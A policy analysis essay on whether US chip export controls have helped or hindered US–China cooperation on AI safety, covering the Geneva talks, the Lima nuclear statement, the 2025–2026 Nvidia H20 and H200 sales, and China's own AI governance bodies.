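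These conditions apply to a single project, so China could satisfy them every time and still face the same law the next year. Wolf's reasons for the ban were espionage, the Chinese military's role in the space programme and the government's treatment of its own people. Chinese space officials could not have offered to change all of that in return for working with NASA.

China was already outside the International Space Station when the Wolf Amendment passed in 2011, although people often blame the amendment for its absence. The United States, Russia, Canada, Japan and European countries signed the station's founding agreement in 1998 without China. The amendment made it much harder to let China in later, because NASA could not freely negotiate with the Chinese space agency.

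China would almost certainly have built its own space station without Wolf's 2011 ban. Its leaders approved a human spaceflight programme in 1992 with a space station as its last stage, and they approved the station's construction in 2010, so the ban cannot have started the project. China launched the first module in 2021 and completed the basic station in late 2022. If China had been able to send astronauts to the International Space Station, it might have built its own later or made it smaller.

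The Moon programme is similar. China launched its first lunar orbiter in 2007, four years before the ban. In 2024 it became the first country to bring back samples from the far side, and it plans to land astronauts by 2030. The ban may have had more effect on the choice of partners. China and Russia lead a project for a lunar research station, while the United States leads a separate group of countries that have signed the Artemis Accords, a set of principles for exploring space. The argument about denial and institutions predicts two rival groups like these. But China has its own rockets, space station and lunar landers, so it would probably have wanted to lead its own group even without the ban.

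### Warnings about satellite collisions

If two satellites collide, the debris can threaten everyone else's satellites for years. The United States and China have both left dangerous debris in orbit. NASA reports that the International Space Station moved twice within a week in November 2024, first to avoid a piece of an American military weather satellite that had exploded by accident, and then to avoid a piece of a satellite that China had destroyed in a 2007 weapons test.

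When two working satellites are on course to pass too close, their operators need to agree on who will move, because if both do, they may move into each other's path. The Wolf Amendment has not stopped the United States and China from sharing information to avoid collisions. In 2021 NASA and the Chinese space agency shared data on the orbits of their spacecraft around Mars. But around Earth, the warnings went only from the United States to China for years. Alvin Drew, NASA's director of space sustainability, said that NASA would tell the Chinese about a possible collision, ask them not to move their satellite, and move its own.

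On 1 October 2025 the Chinese space agency initiated contact with NASA about a possible satellite collision. It recommended that NASA hold still while China manoeuvred, according to Space.com's *China reached out to NASA to avoid a potential satellite collision*. Drew announced this at a congress in Sydney the next day and said that China had never initiated such contact before. The Space Review reports that he also described exchanging collision data with China as difficult.

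China took this step after 14 years of the ban, with no sign that Congress would lift it. Denial without terms therefore did not prevent cooperation on incident alerts, where each side protects its own property by warning the other, though it may have delayed that cooperation. By then China may also have become better at tracking objects in orbit. It had begun launching large satellite constellations, so it had more to lose from a collision than in 2011, which fits the prediction that China cooperates more on safety as its stake grows. A single message is weak evidence, though, and agreeing on who moves a satellite requires neither country to give up anything it wants.

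### Which pattern the chip controls resemble

The chip controls look more like the Wolf Amendment than the missile sanctions. BIS issued them in October 2022 on the grounds that China could use advanced chips to build weapons and abuse human rights. The rules included no step, on AI safety or anything else, that would lead Washington to lift them, and it is hard to see what such a step could be. The missile sanctions punished sales, which China could stop. The chip controls are meant to limit China's computing power, so Washington cannot offer to lift them without giving up their purpose.

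If the comparison is sound, the controls give China no reason to make safety promises, because it would face the same restrictions after making them. China might still cooperate where it saw a danger to itself, as it did with satellites, but not because of the controls.

Unlike the space ban, the chip controls have changed in response to bargaining, as the H20 and H200 sales and the suspended affiliates rule show. BIS can also change its licensing policy without waiting for Congress. There is therefore a good case that the controls already have terms for easing them, and that a president could add AI safety to those terms. So far, however, the terms have concerned money and trade, not safety.

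Supporters of the controls can also argue that terms for lifting them are overrated. China made Washington much the same missile promise several times in return for concessions, and Pakistan still got the means to make its own missiles. McGuire's plan to keep chips out of the safety talks would avoid repeated concessions for one promise. Chips would also be a riskier concession than satellites. Washington licensed each satellite separately, so it could stop after a breach, and the satellite ended up in orbit rather than in a Chinese laboratory. A chip keeps working after China breaks its word, though rented computing power is closer to the satellite licences because a provider can cut it off.

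The missile bargains also depended on China wanting what Washington withheld. Chinese rocket companies badly needed American customers in 1991. In early 2026, Beijing refused to let its companies buy Nvidia's H200, which suggests that it now values independence from American chips more than access to some of them. It might choose differently if Washington offered Nvidia's best chips.

The missile promises also did not require China to limit its own forces. It gave up some exports but kept building missiles for itself throughout the 1990s. The closest equivalent in AI would be a promise not to release open-weight models with dangerous abilities. Chinese companies would lose foreign users, but China could still develop the models. Accepting verified limits on development would be a much larger concession than any China made in exchange for satellite licences.

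## Chip controls and AI talks under Biden, 2022 to 2024

The chip controls did not stop China from talking to the United States about AI. In the two years or so after the first controls, China signed an international declaration on AI risks, held official AI talks with the Biden administration and agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. None of these steps required China to give up much. The controls did more harm to the substance of the talks. People who attended the only official round, in Geneva in May 2024, say the Chinese side quickly turned from the dangers of AI to the American restrictions.

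| Date | Main new restrictions | Step towards cooperation | Rung on the ladder | Cost to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First broad US chip controls | – | – | – |
| October to November 2023 | US closes gaps in the controls | China signs the Bletchley Declaration | Shared declaration | Almost nothing |
| November 2023 | The tighter controls take effect | Biden and Xi agree at Woodside to hold AI talks | Promise of talks | Nothing |
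| May 2024 | US raises tariffs on the day of the talks | Officials meet in Geneva | Talks | Almost nothing |
| August 2024 | – | Both sides agree to a second round, with no date | Promise of talks | Nothing |
| November 2024 | – | Joint statement on human control of nuclear weapons | Shared declaration | Little |
| December 2024 | US tightens controls on chipmaking tools and memory; China bans mineral exports to the US | – | – | – |

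### Two agreements soon after tighter controls

China did not break off cooperation on AI safety in the weeks after BIS announced its first major tightening of the controls on 17 October 2023. It objected to the new rules and launched its own Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October. But two weeks later it attended a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, where, according to The Diplomat, it joined the United States, the European Union and 25 other countries in signing a declaration on cooperation against the risks of frontier AI. The Bletchley Declaration sets no limits and provides for no inspections, so China gave up almost nothing by signing.

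China was choosier about military AI and did not join an American-led declaration on its responsible use that same month, according to Han (2024), in *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on ‘risks’*. In March 2024, China and more than 120 other countries co-sponsored an American resolution on AI at the United Nations, so American authorship cannot be the whole reason it stayed out of the declaration. Beijing may have been less willing to sign a text about its own armed forces.

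Presidents Biden and Xi met in Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023, two days before the tighter controls took effect. The official Chinese account, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023), reports that Xi told Biden export controls and sanctions "seriously hurt China's legitimate interests" and asked for steps to lift the sanctions. Xi nevertheless agreed at the same meeting to official talks on AI.

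Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI without settling their purpose, and the two governments described the agreement differently. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) gives the purpose as addressing the risks of advanced AI and improving its safety. The Chinese account lists only "China-U.S. government talks on AI", with no mention of risk or safety. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) called the agreement modest and noted that the Chinese version was vaguer.

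Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, believes Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, were sincere. He said in The Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that both seemed convinced the technology required some cooperation, though they felt much less urgency than the Americans did. According to the article, they appeared serious about setting up an emergency channel for AI, like the red phone of the Cold War. This channel for incident alerts would have been one level above anything the two countries achieved under Biden.

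At Woodside, China agreed to AI talks within a month of tighter chip controls. The timing does not show that the controls caused China to agree, though a supporter of McGuire's theory might argue that they did. Biden and Xi also restarted military talks that day, set up a working group on illegal drugs and promised more passenger flights, so the AI talks look like part of a general improvement in relations. Xi asked for relief from the restrictions, but neither government reported that he offered any safety commitment in return.

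### The Geneva talks

*China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (China-US Focus, 2024) reports that officials from the two countries spent months preparing the first round of talks. They disagreed about its purpose. The Institute for China-America Studies, a Washington think tank quoted by Han, expected Beijing to prefer to discuss developing AI cooperatively, while Washington wanted to discuss managing high-risk frontier models.

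Before the meeting, American officials ruled out what China wanted. They told reporters that they would not promote technical collaboration or joint frontier research, and that policies protecting American technology were "not up for negotiation". They expected no joint statement. One of them added that the United States would have more credibility with other countries if it were seen to engage seriously with China on safety, which gave Washington a reason to hold the meeting even if it achieved nothing with China.

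Beijing had similar reasons. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment told Han that China expected to gain insight and influence from international discussions of AI, and wanted to look like a responsible power. A government can pursue both goals without accepting any limits.

The two delegations met at a Geneva hotel on 14 May 2024. The Japan Times (2024) reports that they talked for seven hours, with about nine officials on each side:

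- Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology and national security at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the Americans. They brought officials from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department.
- Yang Tao, head of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese. He brought officials from the science and industry ministries, the state planning agency, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

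Each government published a short summary afterwards. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) stresses that AI must be safe, secure and trustworthy, and says that the Americans raised concerns about "the misuse of AI, including by the PRC". PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China* notes that Watson did not explain what misuse she meant. The Chinese summary, which Geopolitechs translated, says that AI should be beneficial, safe and fair, and that the United Nations should lead in governing it. It also records China's "stern stance" on American restrictions.

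Both governments called the talks constructive, and both made a point of telling the public that they had complained. The meeting produced no agreement.

#### The American account

The account now common in Washington is more critical. Four attendees told The Times that the Americans had arrived with high hopes, but that the Chinese side treated the danger of runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls, which it saw as another attempt to hold China back. Singer writes that the United States brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China brought foreign policy experts who wanted the controls lifted. In their Brookings commentary *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) also blame this mismatch for moving the discussion into politics and trade.

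The lists of participants only partly support this story. The two leaders of the American team held policy jobs, and their team included the Commerce Department, which runs the chip controls. The Chinese team included the science ministry and the regulator that oversees AI services. The high hopes also fit poorly with what American officials said in public beforehand. Breaking Defense described them as "at pains to lower expectations", though governments often do that before a meeting they care about.

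The choice of leader is better evidence of a mismatch. Geopolitechs notes that the Chinese Foreign Ministry's arms control department negotiates on global AI governance, but the ministry chose its North America department to lead instead. This suggests that Beijing saw the meeting more as part of its relations with Washington than as a discussion of AI safety. If so, it is hard to separate the mismatch from the chip dispute as causes, because the restrictions were Beijing's main complaint about American AI policy.

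#### What the Chinese side thought

The American account comes largely from interviews given two years later, when the interviewees had a failure to explain. The best source on the Chinese view, apart from the official summary, is Geopolitechs, written by a former international lawyer who took part in several expert discussions on AI governance in the months before Geneva. He found most Chinese experts more concerned with China's right to develop AI than with catastrophic risks. They wanted to know, for example, how far American controls and sanctions would go.

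Some of them also thought that China was already ahead in regulating AI. Chinese companies had to watermark AI content, check that their training data was legal and evaluate the safety of their models. The US Congress had passed no comparable law, and the United States relied on voluntary promises and an executive order that the next president might cancel. By this account, China's government and companies had little confidence that Washington meant to regulate AI or could.

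The Chinese delegates may therefore have been sincere when they treated runaway AI as a theoretical problem. Sullivan thinks so, and told The Times that China was less focused on artificial general intelligence than the United States was and found talk of losing control of AI abstract. The delegates did take some dangers seriously. The Japan Times reports that both sides stressed that they wanted to prevent disasters such as a nuclear war triggered by a computer.

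Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, is more suspicious of Chinese claims to be uninterested in artificial general intelligence and ignorant of its risks. The Times adds that China has a history of claiming to be behind to win concessions, as when it negotiated its entry to the World Trade Organization.

If Sullivan is right, lifting the controls would have removed a complaint from the agenda without making China want limits on frontier AI. By Remler's account, Chinese officials understood the danger but used the talks to bargain for chips anyway. If so, the controls gave Washington leverage. But according to Singer, the Biden administration rejected any trade of chips for safety commitments, so it is not known what China would have offered.

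### The statement on nuclear weapons

At their last meeting as presidents, in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China had never said this before, according to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). The United States had made the same commitment in 2022, and shortly before the Geneva talks a State Department official had urged China to match it, as RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024) reports.

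Sullivan (2026) writes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that the sentence took more than a year to negotiate. He says this was because Chinese officials distrust American proposals for reducing risk, whatever the subject, and because Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies, so an agreement with Washington would show a difference between Beijing and Moscow. Zhao had told Han in May that Chinese experts supported keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons, but that China's leaders found the topic "politically unappealing".

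The outcome was still uncertain in the autumn of 2024. At the press briefing in Lima, a reporter pointed out that China had recently refused to sign a text with much the same promise at a conference in Seoul, and asked what had changed. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024), Sullivan replies that he cannot speak for China's decision-making, and says only that the two sides had no such agreement at Woodside and now had one. China may have preferred to make the promise as the equal of the United States in a meeting of two presidents, rather than sign a conference text.

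MacCarthy and Schonander argue that the two governments negotiated when and where to make the announcement, not the policy itself. Each had its own reasons for keeping humans in charge, and neither made its restraint depend on the other's. Sullivan said much the same in Lima when he denied that anyone was about to hand nuclear weapons to AI. This is compatible with his year of negotiation, since the difficulty was getting China to say publicly, alongside the United States, something it already believed.

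China therefore gave up little. The statement put some diplomatic distance between China and Russia, but China kept all its weapons and accepted no inspections. The statement also didn't define "human control", so a system in which an officer has 30 seconds to approve an AI's recommendation might comply.

Chips came up in Lima too. Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* reprints both governments' accounts. In the Chinese one, Xi names China's "development right" as one of four red lines and attacks "small yard, high fences", the Biden administration's phrase for strict controls on a few technologies. He does not seem to have made the nuclear statement conditional on relief from the controls.

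The two governments' accounts again differed outside the agreed sentence. In the American account, the presidents affirmed the need to address AI risks, improve AI safety and develop military AI prudently. The Chinese account omits all three and refers instead to international cooperation and "AI for good". China was willing to make one specific promise about nuclear weapons with the United States, but it still would not describe AI safety in general as a shared project.

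Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the nuclear statement as the dialogue's most significant advance and the other results as modest. But the statement was one sentence about a policy both countries already followed, and it was on the second-lowest rung.

### Minerals instead of AI talks

BIS tightened the controls on chipmaking tools and memory on 2 December 2024, just over two weeks after Lima. China retaliated the next day by banning exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and some very hard industrial materials to the United States, and by announcing stricter checks on graphite exports. Manufacturers use gallium and germanium in specialised chips and infrared sensors, and antimony in ammunition. China had already required export licences for gallium and germanium since August 2023.

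China thus responded to technology denial with denial of its own, but it did not withdraw the nuclear statement or declare the AI dialogue over. In July 2024, by contrast, it had suspended nuclear arms control talks and openly blamed American arms sales to Taiwan. China complained about chip controls at every meeting for two years but never publicly suspended the AI dialogue because of them. This counts against the prediction that China would respond to tighter controls by breaking off talks.

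December was not a severe test, though, because no AI meeting was on the calendar for China to cancel and Biden had less than seven weeks left in office. The mineral ban gave Beijing a way to retaliate against the controls without offering anything on AI safety, and leverage it could use in later trade negotiations.

### Why no second round followed

When Sullivan visited Wang Yi in Beijing in late August 2024, they agreed to hold a second round of AI talks "at an appropriate time", according to the Chinese summary in Pekingnology's *Readouts of Wang Yi*. The second round did not take place under Biden. Xiao (2026) observes in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* that the United States and China then went two years without a formal dialogue on AI.

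The chip controls are the most obvious possible reason that the second round of talks didn't happen. If Chinese officials went to Geneva hoping to loosen the controls and learned that Washington would not discuss them, they had little to gain from going back. A week after the meeting, RSIS predicted that the controls would remain a source of friction. But China agreed to a second round in August, when it already knew that the controls were not negotiable. It may have agreed out of courtesy, since the promise required no concessions and set no date.

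The American election explains the timing at least as well. By late August the vote was ten weeks away, and Chinese officials had reason to wait for the result before offering anything. RSIS had warned in May that a second Trump administration might suspend the talks. The gap after January 2025 was partly an American choice. Sullivan told The Times that he advised Trump's team to continue the dialogue and that they "didn't seem particularly interested in it".

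Bad diplomacy contributed too. Ryan Hass, who worked on China policy in the Obama White House, calls the Geneva meeting "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared" in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). He says the two sides arrived with different ideas of the agenda and what they could achieve. Months of preparation evidently had not produced agreement on the meeting's subject. With better preparation, the two sides might have discussed the controls in a separate session, or left them to the consultations on export control enforcement that Biden and Xi had approved at Woodside. On the day of the talks, Biden also announced large tariff increases on Chinese goods, including a quadrupling of the duty on electric cars. Xiao has urged both governments to avoid this kind of timing.

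On this evidence, the chip controls better explain why the Geneva talks achieved so little than why there was no second meeting. The Chinese delegation used time meant for safety to complain about the controls. But even without that grievance, it would have doubted that runaway AI was urgent, and it would have faced an American government about to change.

American officials also limited the talks by excluding technical collaboration from the start. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives a possible reason. Some safety work, including tests for dangerous abilities, could help a rival build stronger models. Research into how models work internally has sometimes led to more efficient designs, which are most useful to developers who are short of chips. A government that denies China computing power to stay ahead therefore has a reason to withhold some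 safety methods as well.

Denial can reduce cooperation by shutting China out, without changing its willingness to cooperate. In November 2024, the month of the nuclear statement, the United States and its partners launched an International Network of AI Safety Institutes to share methods for testing advanced models. MacCarthy and Schonander regret that it excluded China. While the network was closed to it, China could not take part in exchanging testing methods, however willing it was.

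RAND suggests starting with less sensitive subjects, such as incident reporting, which all three of China's existing AI regulations already required in some form. It also warns against waiting, since a history of contact between experts helped the United States share its nuclear locks with the Soviet Union during the Cold War, and the lack of such contact hindered similar cooperation with China. Unofficial talks maintained some contact on AI. Brookings and Tsinghua University began a dialogue on AI and security in October 2019, three years before the first chip controls, and had held nine rounds by February 2024, according to CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024). The dialogue was still running in the summer of 2026.

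## When the controls were loosened: Nvidia chip sales in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025 the Trump administration began to relax some of the restrictions that Chinese officials had complained about in Geneva. If the restrictions had been holding back cooperation on AI safety, relaxing them should have brought some of it back. China agreed to new AI talks ten months later, but by then it had refused most of the chips, and neither government publicly linked the talks to the chips.

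### What Washington allowed, and why

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. According to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia faces $5.5B sales hit from new constraints on H20 chip exports* (2025), officials feared that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer and imposed the requirement for the "indefinite future". The requirement lasted three months. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and orders it could no longer use (Nvidia, 2025).

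Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave two reasons for the reversal in July. One was a bargain over the rare earth magnets that American manufacturers buy from China. The Japan Times quotes him as saying that the administration "put that in the trade deal with the magnets". The other was commercial. *Lutnick* (Rabello, 2025) quotes him as saying that the United States should sell China its "fourth best" chip, so that Chinese developers "get addicted to the American technology stack".

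On 8 December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, President Trump said he would allow sales of the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the United States taking a 25% cut. The Bureau of Industry and Security set the conditions in January 2026. Exporters had to show that the sales would not delay deliveries to American customers, and that sales to China and Macau would not exceed half of sales within the United States. Buyers had to keep unauthorised users off the chips, and an independent American laboratory had to test them. The chips therefore travel from the factory in Taiwan to the United States, where the government collects its 25% as a tariff, and then to China.

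These conditions protect American supply and security but do not require buyers to test their models for dangerous abilities or report accidents. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), justified the sales in a BIS press release by saying they would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

### Beijing's refusal of the chips

China did not treat the resumption of H20 sales as a favour. Its Commerce Ministry said on 18 July that Washington had approved the sales on its own initiative, which contradicted Lutnick's account of a trade for magnets. The ministry also asked Washington to lift other restrictions and complained about American guidance from May against Huawei's AI chips. Its statement, translated in Pekingnology's *U.S. greenlighted H20 chips export on its own initiative, China says* (2025), did not mention AI safety.

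Two weeks later, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over concerns that the H20 could be tracked and turned off remotely (Tang 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*). This objection is a problem for enforcing a safety agreement through chips, since Belfield's plan depends on hardware with both capabilities.

By 12 August, Chinese authorities had sent notices discouraging a range of companies from using the H20, most strongly for government and security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips* cites a Financial Times report that three Chinese agencies stepped up their campaign for Chinese chips because they found Lutnick's remarks "insulting". Nvidia eventually stopped making the H20.

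The H200 fared little better at first. Trump wrote that Xi had "responded positively" to the news that the US would allow shipments of the chip to China, DW reports. But Beijing had already told companies not to use American technology, according to ARY News' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says*, and it let in no H200s before the Beijing summit of May 2026.

Beijing then began to ration the chips. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company could buy up to 100,000 chips under its American licence but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that by November several large internet companies had about 10,000 each, while about 600,000 more were in Hong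 Kong awaiting Beijing's approval.

Nvidia said on 17 November that it had stopped shipping H200-class chips to China and had no plans to resume. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of them in the quarter to 25 October. If the stockpile was 600,000 chips, as estimated, that would be $4,000 each, far below the market price. Either Nvidia booked most of the revenue from the stockpile in another quarter or the estimate is too high.

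Three days later Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of "a paucity of orders from the Chinese", AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. He attributed it to China's effort to build its own chips. But orders were scarce because the government withheld permission, even though Chinese companies badly wanted the H200. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier.

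### What China did on AI safety

China's clearest gesture toward cooperation on AI between the return of the H20 and the H200 decision came on 30 October 2025, when Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump in Busan* (2025), Xi sees "good potential" for joint work on AI, which he lists with illegal immigration, telecom fraud, money laundering and infectious diseases. The account does not mention any danger from AI. The two presidents were also settling a trade dispute that day, which would be enough to explain the friendly language.

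No comparable step followed the H200 decision for about five months. On 6 May 2026, Reuters' *US, China weigh launch of official discussions on AI, WSJ reports* (2026) said the two governments were considering official AI talks. Bessent was leading for the United States, and China had not yet named his counterpart. According to The Decoder's *The US and China are considering formal talks on AI*, Vice Finance Minister Liao Min had been involved for China so far, and possible topics included unexpected behaviour in AI models, autonomous weapons and attacks by non-state groups using open-source tools. China's ambassador in Washington called for the two countries to compete at making AI safer. The presidents agreed to hold talks the following week.

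| American step | What officials said they wanted | Beijing's response on chips | AI safety between the two countries in the following months |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025: H20 sales allowed again | Rare earth magnets, and Chinese developers who depend on American technology | Summons Nvidia and discourages purchases | Xi names AI as a field for joint work in October |
| December 2025: Trump announces H200 sales | 25% for the US government | Has already told companies to avoid American technology | No clear step |
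| January 2026: H200 licensing rule | American leadership in AI | Lets no H200s in before the May summit | The governments consider AI talks in early May |

Before the summit, neither government appears to have publicly offered to trade the H20 or the H200 for anything on AI safety. That idea came from analysts such as Mallaby. Officials could have discussed it in private, but the one exchange Lutnick described was for magnets, and China denied that exchange.

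The result fits neither argument's prediction about loosening the controls. China did not take the chips and lose interest in limits, but it went no further than talks, the lowest rung of the ladder. Alarm over Anthropic's Mythos, which Lawder notes had sent banks hurrying to repair their software, explains the timing of the talks better than the previous winter's chip decision.

### Why relief brought so little

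Some supporters of the controls say that the diplomatic damage has already been done. On this view, selling China some chips will not be enough to restore its trust, so easing the controls gives away an advantage and gains nothing.

Opponents answer that trust can partly recover. They say that never imposing a restriction is best for trust, but lifting one is still better than keeping it. They give two examples. Financial markets fell when Trump announced his tariffs in April 2025 and partly recovered when he withdrew some of them. China and the United States fought each other in Korea in the 1950s, yet by 2000 the United States had granted China permanent normal trade relations. The second example suggests that ten months may be far too short to see an effect.

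The H20 was a poor test of either view, because Washington had allowed the chip, banned it and allowed it again within four months. Brookings and Jason Hsu of the Hudson Institute, writing in The Washington Times (2026), both think the Chinese have learned that Washington could cut off the H200 too. But this is distrust of the United States as a supplier, and a government that refuses to build its AI industry on American chips can still exchange warnings about AI accidents with American officials.

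The claim that the controls have already done their damage to trust can be checked against what happens to AI talks after new restrictions. The talks should suffer little further damage if the claim is true, but they should be set back if trust still rises and falls with policy.

The chips may have been too small a concession. This is plausible for the H20, which Lutnick considered comparable to Huawei's best (Export Compliance Daily, 2025). It is less plausible for the H200, which Chinese chips have yet to match and buyers were paying triple for. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips would be a larger offer, since sellers in China ask more than 20 million yuan for a server that uses them. If Beijing rejected those too, the size of the concession would not be the problem.

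China's drive for self-reliance explains the refusal better. Brookings compares it to China's treatment of foreign payment cards. From the early 2000s, regulators kept Visa and Mastercard out of domestic payments while the Chinese network UnionPay developed, even though merchants had worse service in the meantime. China lost a World Trade Organization case over this in 2012 but did not give Mastercard a licence until 2020. The Rhodium Group finds that the American plan to keep China dependent on American technology conflicts with China's aim of ending that dependence.

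Beijing's limits on H200 purchases in 2026 support this explanation. In July, according to a report in The Information cited by AsiaOne, Chinese officials told companies they could buy limited numbers of H200s for training models, but wanted them to prioritize Chinese processors for running finished models. Beijing was letting in foreign chips where its own were weakest and keeping the rest of the market for Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers.

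American policy may still matter, because fear of another cutoff is one of the reasons China wants self-reliance. An offer of chipmaking equipment would help show what Beijing wants. A government set on independence might refuse finished chips but accept the machines to make its own, while one that had given up on American suppliers would refuse both. Washington is very unlikely to make that offer. If self-reliance is Beijing's main motive, finished chips are worth less each year as something to offer in exchange for a safety agreement.

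It is also possible that Beijing never linked chips closely to AI safety. Xi spoke of working together on AI before Trump allowed H200 sales to China, and he agreed to talks while his own government was keeping the chip out. According to Brookings, US trade representative Jamieson Greer said that chip controls were not a major topic at the May summit. But the Chinese delegation in Geneva had turned a meeting about AI risks into one about American restrictions, and a Fudan University analysis of the May summit discusses chip controls and AI governance together.

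China agreed to AI talks in 2023 and again in 2026 while important export controls were in force, so the controls evidently don't decide whether it attends. They could still decide what it is willing to concede. To settle this, we would need to know what Chinese negotiators ask for when Americans propose something demanding, such as verified limits. If they ask for chips, the link between controls and cooperation is real, but if they object to the inspections themselves, it is probably weak.

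### Why commercial sales are a weak test

Washington allowed the chip sales in return for money, minerals and market share. China had no reason to respond with a step on AI safety, because nobody had asked for one or suggested that it would lead to better chips. In the missile disputes of the 1990s, by contrast, China knew which promise would end the sanctions.

The sales are also weak evidence about the effect of goodwill, because Lutnick said publicly that they were meant to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology and one step behind. A Chinese official could reasonably see that as another form of containment, particularly as the guidance against Huawei's chips was only two months old. Even if denial reduces China's willingness to cooperate, loosening the controls on these terms might not have increased it.

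Two different tests would be fairer. Washington could test whether China would trade cooperation for chips by offering chips that Beijing wants in return for a specific step, such as exchanging methods for testing dangerous models, and saying what would end the supply. To test whether relief builds trust, it would have to lift a restriction without asking for anything in return, keep it lifted for several years and stop describing the sales as a way to keep China behind.

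## China's own AI governance institutions and safety rules

While the chip controls were in force, China set up its own AI governance bodies, and its officials began to warn publicly that people could lose control of AI. The controls gave the new bodies a grievance and a selling point, but China also had other reasons to create them. Chinese concern about AI risk grew despite the controls, yet Beijing refused to slow development.

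### What China has launched

| Date | Initiative or body | On technology barriers | What it does | Who has joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | Opposes "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" | States principles | Nobody (a Chinese proposal) |
| July 2024 | UN resolution on building AI capacity | Asks for open, non-discriminatory business conditions | Encourages training and aid, without binding anyone | More than 140 co-sponsors, including the United States |
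| February 2025 | China AI Safety and Development Association | Mentions only "geopolitical tensions" | Represents China in talks with foreign safety institutes | Chinese universities and research centres |
| July 2025 | Global AI Governance Action Plan | Asks countries to "reduce and remove technology barriers" | Lists 13 areas for joint work | Nobody (a Chinese proposal) |
| Proposed July 2025, founded July 2026 | World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) | No mention in Xinhua's summary of the founding agreement | Promotes cooperation on AI and its governance | 29 founding members, and 37 members by August 2026 |

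The complaint about technology denial takes up two sentences of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, which has longer passages on privacy, discrimination, military AI and human control. The ministry's *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) is mostly about development, including data, energy and computing power for poorer countries, and one of its 13 points is on safety. In a rare case of cooperation, the US and Chinese governments each co-sponsored the other's UN resolution on AI, as the White House noted after the Lima meeting of November 2024.

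WAICO is the most ambitious of the five. Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) also lists Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon. By August WAICO had 37 members, which by a Chinese estimate cover nearly half the world's land and population, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) from SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standard-setting.

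As of December 2026, WAICO is a young intergovernmental organisation with a headquarters in Shanghai, a signed agreement and a few dozen members. Its stated aim is to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". Xinhua's account mentions no power to inspect members or limit what they build.

So far China has mostly offered other countries help with using AI. It announced 5,000 training places for developing countries at the conference where it launched WAICO, according to CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026). China also promised to improve access to computing power in an official plan released the same day, as reported in Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). But China has only about a tenth of the world's AI compute, so it may have little to share.

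### Whether the chip controls caused them

The best evidence that denial pushed China to build its own institutions is timing. Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, the day after BIS tightened the chip controls. State media immediately linked the two. Global Times' *China launches Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) contrasts China's "open, inclusive and fair approach" with an American "blockade", and turns directly from the initiative to the new chip rules.

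But Xi made the announcement at a forum of the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of loans and construction abroad. Governments plan such forums well in advance, and officials could not have drafted the whole text in a day. The AI initiative might still have been a response to the first controls of October 2022, though it would then be odd that so little of it concerns them.

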